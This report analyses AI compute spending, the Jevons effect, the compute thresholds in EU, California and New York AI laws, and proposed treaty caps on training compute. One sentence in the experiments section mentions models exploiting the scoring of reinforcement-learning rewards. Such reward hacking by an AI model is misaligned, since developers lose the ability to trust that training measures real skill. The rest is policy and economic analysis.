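Anthropic spends heavily on compute, although its training runs are modest. Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly figure, annualized, is about 90 times the 2023 total. Epoch AI puts the growth at 4× a year, compared with 3× for OpenAI.

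Final training runs can account for only a small part of this. Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP works at the rate that DeepSeek and Meta both achieved, 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, at $2 per chip-hour:

10^26 / (1.2 × 10^18) ≈ 83 million chip-hours, or about $170 million

That is less than 2 percent of one quarter's spending. Reinforcement learning raises the cost because it uses chips less efficiently. If half of the operations went to reinforcement learning and the chips ran those at a fifth of their usual speed, the total cost would be $500 million, still only 5 percent of the quarter's spending.

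Experiments use much of the remaining compute. Researchers test a new method on models of several sizes to see whether its benefit holds up. Reinforcement learning needs its own experiments because a team has to find tasks and rewards that teach a model something without letting it exploit the scoring. Each trial can involve millions of generated answers, and discarded trials do not count towards the released model's training compute.

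Serving users takes another large share. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give a hypothetical example of the disclosure they would like companies to make. The laboratory in the example uses 64 percent of its compute for research and development on capabilities, 19 percent for serving customers and 4 percent for classifiers that screen for misuse, with the remainder split between other research and idle chips. This split is consistent with the finding of Bengio and colleagues that research and development takes most of AI companies' compute spending.

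If SemiAnalysis is right, DeepSeek likewise spent far more on servers than the quoted cost of training V3. Laboratories in both countries spend heavily on experiments before a cheap final training run. Barnett found that many individual innovations needed little compute to develop, but a laboratory doesn't know in advance which ideas those will be.

### Budgets as a milder scarcity

American laboratories run short of compute too. Epoch AI says that demand for AI chips continues to outstrip supply. Chips used to serve customers can't run experiments at the same time, so managers have to decide how much compute each team gets.

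The largest developers also do not have most of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Each could have used more if it had been able to pay for it.

Money and supply limit the compute available to both American and Chinese laboratories. Export controls limit Chinese laboratories further, so the comparison is between two degrees of scarcity. The American record shows that developers can make large efficiency gains without export controls. No laboratory has ever had unlimited compute, so we can't tell from this record whether developers would make the same gains if they had it.

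If scarcity strongly drives efficiency, however, greater scarcity should produce bigger gains. The United States has seven or eight times as much AI compute as China, yet the efficiency rankings of Mertens and colleagues did not match access to chips, and the new figures for Claude narrow DeepSeek's apparent lead. Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster than OpenAI's, which is evidence against scarcity as the source of its claimed efficiency. But Anthropic started from a small base, and its researchers may have learned to use compute efficiently then.

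The kind of shortage still affects which methods a laboratory chooses. A company with a tight budget cuts its largest expenses. DeepSeek gave up tensor parallelism because the links between its chips were slow, and Meta had no reason to do the same. American progress is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone would have done this kind of engineering on unrestricted hardware.

### Why efficiency can increase the use of compute

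In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. Each engine burned less coal for the same work, but steam power became so much cheaper that people used it for many more things. Economists now call this the Jevons effect.

It can happen with compute as well. Suppose a company's customers run a million tasks a day, and each task takes 10^15 FLOP, for a total of 10^21. A better method then cuts the compute per task by a factor of four, and the company lowers its price in proportion. If customers respond by running 8 million tasks a day, the total is

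(8 × 10^6) × (2.5 × 10^14) = 2 × 10^21 FLOP

or twice as much as before. If they run only 3 million, the total falls by a quarter to 7.5 × 10^20.

In general, if efficiency improves by a factor of A and the number of tasks grows by a factor of A^e, compute use changes by a factor of A^(e − 1). The exponent e measures how strongly customers respond to price, and compute use rises whenever e is greater than 1. It is 1.5 in the first case and about 0.8 in the second.

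Training can work the same way. A laboratory with a fourfold efficiency gain could train its existing model for a quarter of the cost, but it usually prefers to train a better one. If that model brings in enough revenue, a larger training budget becomes worthwhile. Even under export controls, DeepSeek used about three times as much compute for V4-Pro as for V3, although its methods had become more efficient.

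In the compute version of Acemoglu's argument, scarcity discourages the search for better methods if value rises faster than the logarithm of effective compute. The Jevons effect, in which a laboratory wants more compute as its methods improve, occurs under the same condition. If efficiency is driving up American demand for chips, there is therefore reason to doubt that taking chips away would make American laboratories more inventive. The argument leaves out competitors' reactions, and a company fighting to survive might behave differently.

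Demand for chips has not fallen, although investors who sold Nvidia shares after DeepSeek released R1 seemed to expect that efficient models would need less hardware. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. This growth is consistent with a Jevons effect but does not prove one. Models also became more useful and investors supplied far more money, so laboratories might have bought just as many chips even with the old methods.

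### If spending fell

A long fall in spending would test the scarcity hypothesis better than export controls have, because it would affect experienced American teams that can buy any chip on the market, and those with the best models would have no stronger model to distil from. The fall might change the direction of the teams' research as well as its speed.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a lasting compute shortage could turn research toward methods for small runs. According to an appendix, researchers may have developed scale-dependent improvements because compute was growing. A team has good reason to work on methods for runs several times larger only if it expects its compute to grow.

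In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers for a mixture-of-experts design that improves efficiency by 1.1× in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by 4× in a run of 10^25. If we add a rival method that gives 1.5× at every size, and assume the first method's gain follows a power of compute, the two are equal at about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. A laboratory planning a run of 10^25 would choose the mixture of experts, while one that could never go beyond 10^21 would choose the rival. Over several years, the two laboratories would build up different sets of methods.

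Past progress gives little indication of how productive a search for methods that work in small training runs would be. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements that did not depend on scale raised efficiency by a factor of 2.6 between 2012 and 2023, or about 9 percent a year. Progress at that rate would be very slow if training runs stopped growing. But the estimate leaves out better data and most post-training, and it covers a period when researchers had strong reasons to pursue other methods. If the appendix is right, 9 percent is too low an estimate for a lasting compute shortage.

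Against this, a fall in spending would also cost laboratories their large experiments. Customers bring in revenue, so a company short of money would probably protect the chips that serve them and cut research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a 30 percent fall in total compute that spared every other use would reduce capabilities research from 64 to 34 units, a cut of almost half. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to research compute raised to the power 0.45. With the same researchers, progress would then slow to

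(34 / 64)^0.45 ≈ 0.75

of its previous rate, although this depends on how far researchers can make up for missing compute. Cheaper experiments might also mislead them. Patel and Han warned that small models probably exaggerate the value of carefully selected text, and a team without large runs could not check such a result at full size.

The two effects could easily occur together, with researchers finding more methods for small runs while overall progress slows. The fall in spending would have to last for years to show this, because laboratories keep the chips they own when they stop buying new ones, and a team that expects money to return soon has little reason to abandon methods for large runs.

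No long slowdown has yet tested any of this. Spending at Anthropic and OpenAI is still multiplying every year. Anthropic did delay pre-training of its next model by six weeks in late November 2026, but it cited concerns about AI systems improving themselves, according to Faisal. Nesov guesses that this run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, at least 15 times as much as most 2026 Claude models.

Chip supply could slow the growth of the leading laboratories' compute even if investors keep funding it. These laboratories have been able to expand faster than the world's total compute because others held most of it. Epoch AI expects that they may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production.

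## Laws that use training compute to decide which models to oversee

California and New York have laws for AI models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. It also lets regulators impose its strictest duties on models below that threshold, which neither state's law does.

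### The European Union's presumption

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the lower tier to models that were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must document it for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. These duties also apply to foreign companies once they offer the model in the EU.

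The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent to a model that does. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, and the consolidated text of July 2026 keeps that figure. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

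A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it bears the burden of proof, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

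### California's and New York's definition

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses training compute to define which models and developers it covers (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained one or started to. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

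Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments, and regularly tell the state about risks from their internal use of frontier models. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

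New York's RAISE Act originally used different tests from California's. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's 10^26 and $500 million tests almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for most incident reports and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large frontier developers must also register with the state and share the cost of administering the law.

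### Which operations count

The three laws agree that a developer's own later training counts. The Commission's guidelines go into much more detail than the two state laws:

| Use of compute | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Earlier training of a model the developer starts from | Counts | Counts |
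| Generating private training data, including discarded answers | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that only teach researchers something | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Running the finished model for users | Does not count | Does not count |

The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so V3's 8-bit arithmetic makes no difference to its legal status. Its mixture-of-experts design makes all the difference. The guidelines' shortcut for dense models is six operations per parameter for each token. With all 671 billion of V3's parameters, this would give

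6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

or six times the EU's line. V3 uses only 37 billion parameters per token, so it actually took about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the line. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which did worse overall in DeepSeek's tests, took 3.8 × 10^25 and is well above it.

Post-training can determine whether a model near the threshold crosses it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training, so another 3 × 10^23 would bring it to the 10^25 threshold. R1's post-training took up to about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and developers have since put much more compute into this stage, so V4-Pro is probably over the threshold. But the guidelines accept estimates within 30 percent of the true figure, so an honest estimate could be above or below it.

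The EU has a separate test for companies that modify someone else's model. They take on a provider's duties only if they change the model significantly, and the guidelines' rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose another company had turned V3 into R1. The limit would have been

3.3 × 10^24 / 3 = 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

which is about six times what R1's later training took. By this test, the company could have made one of the best reasoning models of its time without becoming its provider. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach a third and says it may change its approach.

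In California and New York, a fine-tuned version of a frontier model is still a frontier model, because its compute total includes the original training run. But the company that fine-tuned it is probably not a frontier developer, since a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine likewise interprets New York's law as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models.

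None of the laws counts the inference compute a model uses when it answers customers. The EU can still consider the effects of that compute, because its upper tier ultimately depends on capability. The Act's criteria for designation, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include test results, autonomy and the tools a model can use. A regulator could therefore consider what a model can do when it uses a lot of inference compute. The state laws do not use capability to decide which models they cover.

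### Distillation and New York's deleted clause

Under the EU guidelines, a student model's total includes the compute that its teacher used to write the training answers, unless those answers are public. In the earlier example, a large teacher needed 4 × 10^22 FLOP to write 100 billion tokens, which is 0.4 percent of the EU's threshold. The total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, even though training the teacher takes more compute than writing the answers.

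The guidelines treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, and give distillation as an example. A smaller model that a company distils from its own systemic-risk model therefore seems to carry the same duties as the original. If a rival does the distilling, the result is a new model whose training compute is counted separately.

New York's original bill had a clause on distillation. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model in two ways:

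- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million;
- a model distilled from one of those, if the student's own compute cost was above $5 million.

The clause did not survive. The 2026 replacement repealed the whole article, and the new text does not mention distillation.

The original clause was narrower than it looks. DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million for V3 was just above the cost threshold, but the clause would have covered V3 only if its teacher had itself been a frontier model. The duties also applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so a newcomer with one low-cost student model would have had no duties. R1's 32-billion-parameter student was far below the cost threshold. Its 2 × 10^21 FLOP of extra training would take about 1,700 chip-hours at the rate V3's chips worked, or about $3,300 at $2 an hour.

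The clause would mostly have affected large companies that distil their own best models. If Anthropic distilled one of its later Opus 4 models from Mythos, as Vladimir Nesov suspects, and Mythos passed both tests, New York's original law could have covered that Opus model. The current law covers it only if its own training used more than 10^26 operations.

### Four models under the three laws

The table applies the laws to four models as if they came out in 2027, when New York's law will be in force. The frontier model's training compute is Nesov's guess for an Opus 4 model, about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. "Basic" means the EU's lower tier of duties.

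| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU duties for this model | State duties for this model | State duties on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Basic, unless the Commission designates it | None | None |
| DeepSeek-R1, with later training | 3.5 × 10^24 | Basic, unless the Commission designates it | None | None |
| 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 | 2 × 10^21 on top of the base model | Basic, and they stay with Alibaba | None | None |
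| Frontier model below 10^26 | about 7 × 10^25 | Systemic risk | None | Some, if the developer has also trained a model above 10^26 |

DeepSeek has no duties under the state laws because its largest known training run used about 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba keeps the EU duties for the distilled model because DeepSeek's extra training used far less than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that had instead trained a 32-billion-parameter student from scratch would have been its provider, since training a model of that size passes 10^23 FLOP after about half a trillion tokens.

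Open release reduces the EU's basic duties further. If the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model freely, the provider doesn't have to keep technical documentation or appoint an EU representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

The last row depends on the developer's status. A company that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP remains a frontier developer when it releases a better one below that threshold, but transparency reports, risk frameworks and incident reports are compulsory only for the first model. California's whistleblower protections are broader, covering safety staff who report a catastrophic danger from any of the company's general-purpose models, including those below 10^26 FLOP. New York's registration requirement also applies to the company if its revenue is high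 enough.

### Whether efficiency has made the thresholds obsolete

Critics argue that dangerous capabilities will sooner or later fall below any fixed number. Let C be the compute that a capability needs when it first appears, T the legal threshold, and r the yearly factor by which the compute needed falls. New models with the capability can stay below the threshold after

t = ln(C / T) / ln r years

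The compute needed for a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3) if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, or after one year if it improves tenfold. In California and New York, where the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, it would fall below almost immediately. A higher threshold shortens the time before the capability falls below it, and so does faster algorithmic progress, whether or not a chip shortage causes that progress.

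The policy researcher Dean Ball made a more specific criticism. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that lawmakers designed many thresholds before reasoning models existed, and that these thresholds would have missed such models even though they were plainly at the frontier. R1 fits this description, since its training used only a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption.

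Ball also worries that as training runs grow, a fixed threshold will cover more and more models, eventually including those of small companies that may struggle to comply. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold because the compute used to train leading models keeps growing. A single threshold can therefore be both too low for some models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, and too high for others, such as V3.

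The claim that compute thresholds are obsolete is strongest against the two state laws. Both are meant to cover frontier models, but Anthropic has advanced the frontier with models that fall below the laws' thresholds. The EU's presumption still works for the leading American laboratories, since a model trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP is at seven times the EU threshold. It works less well for efficient developers close behind them.

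The gap in the state laws may not change much in practice yet, because they mostly require disclosure. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, mostly without a legal requirement, but those that did so voluntarily could stop.

### Designation below the threshold

Defenders reply that the threshold is only a first filter and that regulators can oversee models below it. The AI Act works this way. Under the Act, models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations are presumed to pose systemic risks, but providers can challenge that presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this power exists for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold.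 Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, and names algorithmic improvements as a possible reason.

The Commission can use this power only if it notices the model. A provider below the threshold has no duty to notify it, and one that releases its model openly may not have to keep the technical documents that would help the Commission judge the model. The Commission can request information and run its own tests, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That team also has to monitor the largest companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

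A more basic difficulty is that the EU's standard moves with the frontier. A designated model must match the most advanced models in capability or impact, and under the guidelines this level is not fixed. Suppose the best models of 2026 can help someone build a weapon, and a model that is cheap to train can do the same in 2029. It is just as dangerous in this respect, but it may be far behind the best models of 2029 and so fail the capability test. The Commission could still designate it for its impact. The criteria include the number of users, and the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. This would help with a popular service, but less with a model that a few people download and run privately. The power to designate therefore addresses the critics' concern well for efficient models near the frontier, such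 as R1 in early 2025, but poorly for older dangerous capabilities that have become cheap to train.

California's law does not support this reply. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lawmakers removed models below the compute threshold from the bill and took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers it covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the Legislature will decide whether to adopt them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. Both considerations favour simple, measurable tests over judgements about capability.

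The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

In New York, the office that runs the law can write rules to implement it and can add reporting requirements. From 2028, its annual reports can also recommend changes to the law. The law does not explicitly let the office change the 10^26 threshold or designate a model below it.

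### Tests based on revenue or the developer

Another defence is that a test of revenue, or of the company as a whole, does not weaken when algorithms improve. A company that earns $10 billion a year is just as easy to identify if it halves its training compute. But California and New York use revenue only to pick out "large frontier developers" from the developers that already meet the compute test. If that company trained each of its models with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have no duties under either law.

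Ball proposes regulating companies rather than individual models. The rules could then cover all of a frontier firm's models, including those it uses only internally, as well as its research practices and security. This would end the odd situation where a company has to report on its larger model but not on a better one trained with less compute. Neither state went that far, though California's whistleblower rules come closest.

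Such a law would still need to define a frontier firm. A revenue test would miss a small company that has an unusually efficient method or cheaply distils a rival's model. A test based on having trained a very large model would bring back the compute threshold, although a company that had crossed it could no longer escape oversight by becoming more efficient.

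## Proposed limits on computing power and research into efficiency

The European, Californian and New York laws let a company train a model of any size if it meets certain duties. Some researchers want governments to go further and ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute. Better algorithms weaken a ban more than they weaken a disclosure rule, because a developer may be able to stay under the limit and still build the kind of model the ban was meant to prevent. Staying under a disclosure threshold only lets a developer avoid some reporting.

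### A draft treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full treaty text. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress in general AI, possibly for decades, while companies keep running the models they already have. The limits are:

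- above 10^24 FLOP, no training at all;
- above 10^23 FLOP, no further training of existing models;
- between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, new training only with approved methods and the consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site;
- below 10^22 FLOP, no oversight.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the proposed maximum computing power, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it.

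The draft would also require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

Others have proposed similar limits. Andrea Miotti and a co-author drafted *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limit as algorithms improve.

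*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to impose a regime like MIRI's, including chip smuggling, war between the United States and China, and the release of a dangerous model. Barnett rates five of the 15, including continued algorithmic progress, as almost impossible to reverse. Governments cannot make people forget a method once it is published, whereas they can still search for smuggled chips.

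Algorithmic progress also weakens both halves of the regime. It lets developers train dangerous models within the legal limits, and then on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett thinks compute governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

### How long a cap would hold

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the cap is 10^24. Developers can reach the capability legally once methods have become 100 times more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, this takes

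t = ln(100) / ln(r) years

or 4.2 years at the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use. A month after they published the draft, Scher estimated the rate at about twentyfold, which would cut the time to 18 months.

This assumes that research continues at its old pace. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which progress depends on experiments:

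dA/dt is proportional to A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. β measures how much harder each further gain is to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. In the model, the long-run growth rate of A is proportional to that of E. If research compute grows half as fast, algorithmic efficiency also grows half as fast, and the cap stays effective for twice as long.

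If research compute stops growing on the day the cap begins, progress slows down more and more, because each gain is harder to find than the last. Solving the equation for a hundredfold gain gives

t = (100^β − 1) / (β × ln r)

With an invented β of 0.5, this is 18 / ln r. The table gives the number of years until the capability fits under the cap:

| Yearly gain when the cap begins | Research unaffected | Progress at half speed | Research compute frozen |
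|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 8.4 | 16 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 5.1 | 10 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

The effect of the cap on research therefore matters about as much as the disputed yearly rate. The last column is optimistic because the model treats compute as the only input to research, leaving out researchers. To support the model, Whitfill and colleagues note that compute and AI's ability to do long software tasks both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but many other explanations would also fit that pattern.

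A cap on the size of training runs also doesn't limit the total compute used for research. A company with 10^26 FLOP available could run 10,000 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each without breaking a cap of 10^24 FLOP. To slow research, a government would have to limit total compute or the research itself.

The cap might still slow progress because the benefit of scale-dependent improvements would stop growing. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues studied delivered gains of 9 percent a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take 53 years, though better data and post-training would shorten this.

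### What past innovations cost to develop

The best evidence on whether a cap would slow research is Barnett's 2025 catalogue of the 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their costs varied widely, as these examples show, with the combined speed of the chips converted to H100s:

| Innovation | Purpose | Total FLOP | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW (2017) | Updating a model's weights | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
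| Transformer (2017) | Basic model design | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.1 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Dividing a model's memory among chips | Negligible | 51 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Faster attention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balancing model size and text | 1.1 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| Latent attention (2024) | Saving memory during inference | 1.6 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Learning from several future tokens at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | Unknown |

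Most of the innovations that took a negligible number of operations to develop, such as ZeRO, do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to show that they worked.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, because about half of the innovations would have fitted within GPT-2's training compute or on eight H100s. His figures can also be compared with MIRI's thresholds. All 36 innovations took less than 10^24 FLOP, so the ban on larger runs would not have stopped any of them. Twenty-four took less than 10^22 FLOP, even with all the experiments in each paper added together, so they would not have needed an inspector's approval. The limit of 16 H100s would have had more effect. Of the 23 innovations whose hardware Barnett could estimate, eight used more than the equivalent of 16 H100s.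 But all eight are ways of training models too large for a few chips, which is the kind of training the treaty would ban anyway.

The catalogue's main weakness is still that it omits failed experiments. If including them multiplied the compute used for every innovation by ten, half of the 36 would still fit under 10^22 FLOP, counting those with negligible compute. If the factor were 100, 14 would fit. The conclusion therefore holds for a large undercount but not an unlimited one, and nobody outside the laboratories knows the real factor.

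Barnett gives several other limits:

- He left out earlier research that the innovations built on.
- Closed models and post-training are missing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have found methods that needed far larger experiments.
- Developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations he lists for V3.

Innovation is also becoming more expensive. Operations grew 2.5-fold a year and the hardware per innovation grew 2.1-fold, while the computing power that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If these trends continued to 2028, the median innovation among those using more than negligible compute would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A cap that would have had little effect on research in 2020 could then have a large effect.

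However, these figures show what researchers used, which may be more than they needed. People with large clusters tend to run large experiments. Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller ones and abandon unpromising ideas sooner. The ideas they turned to would need less compute to test, and might also be more useful for models trained with less compute.

If the scarcity hypothesis is right, a global cap could encourage efficiency research more widely than export controls do, because export controls leave only some laboratories short of compute. Under a cap, no laboratory could beat its rivals by training a larger model, so each would have a stronger reason to look for methods that get more out of 10^24 FLOP. A cap could therefore slow research overall while speeding up the efficiency research that most threatens the cap.

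### Whether researchers can replace compute

A laboratory that loses compute could try to make up for it by hiring more researchers, who might design better experiments and need to run fewer. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well this works by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If σ is zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like one driver per lorry, where extra drivers are useless without extra lorries. If σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other.

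They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The idea is to see how laboratories changed their mix of inputs when prices changed:

ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. At the estimated σ of 2.58, a laboratory uses about six times (2^2.58) as much compute per person if the price of compute halves relative to the wage.

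Their second model counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the best models, so a given amount of compute buys fewer useful experiments as those models grow. The number of experiments is

N = x × (research compute / training compute)

where x is larger if researchers can learn from small tests. If a test a thousandth of the size is good enough, x is 1,000. This model gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the fixed recipe.

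The two models produce opposite results because, for the same purchases, one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, which suggests that they could replace people with compute. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

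An invented example shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose compute and researchers carry equal weight, and a laboratory loses 90 percent of its research compute:

| | σ = 2.58 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort with the same staff | 46% of before | 10% of before |
| Staff needed to make up the loss | 2.5 times as many | No number is enough |

If σ is 2.58, a well-funded laboratory short of chips could make up for most of the shortage by hiring more researchers, and a compute cap would do little to slow research. The laboratory's best hope if σ is zero would be to raise x by getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

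In the second model, a global cap that limited training runs but not research compute would make research easier. A Chinese laboratory under export controls can run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments as training runs grow elsewhere, whereas a cap would shrink the largest runs for everyone. If the limit fell from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP and laboratories kept their research compute, they could run 100 times as many experiments at the maximum size as before.

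The data are insufficient to determine which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The ratio in the second model is therefore the same for every laboratory in every year, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also unstable, since σ fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. There are just two years of data for DeepSeek, the only laboratory under export controls.

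*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the findings inconclusive and suggests better tests. A laboratory could give its teams random amounts of staff and compute, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Lowering the cap over time

The simplest response to algorithmic progress is to keep lowering the cap. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the 10^24 limit would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could make urgent changes immediately. These changes would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved them, and both the United States and China would have a veto.

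The technical body would need to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving to decide how quickly to lower the limits. Published estimates of the yearly improvement range from about 1.6× to 60×, and a regulator that assumed 3× when the true rate was 10× would be behind by a factor of 11 after two years. To address this, MIRI's draft would have the body test models trained in the monitored range to see how capable they are becoming. These tests would miss anything a secret project had discovered.

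A lower cap also doesn't affect models that developers trained legally the year before. Barnett points out that nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. The regulator would therefore have to act before developers could train a dangerous model within the cap.

Each cut also affects more ordinary users. If the threshold were divided by three each year, the ban would reach 10^22 FLOP in 4.2 years. MIRI's draft currently lets anyone use that amount without asking. The draft allows exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but someone would have to decide more and more of these cases.

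### Tracking smaller clusters

Lowering the cap is not enough if people can train dangerous models on hardware that no one watches. Scher and colleagues note that the size of the clusters that need monitoring falls as fast as the compute requirement. At a threefold rate, 16 H100s shrink to one in

ln(16) / ln(3) ≈ 2.5 years

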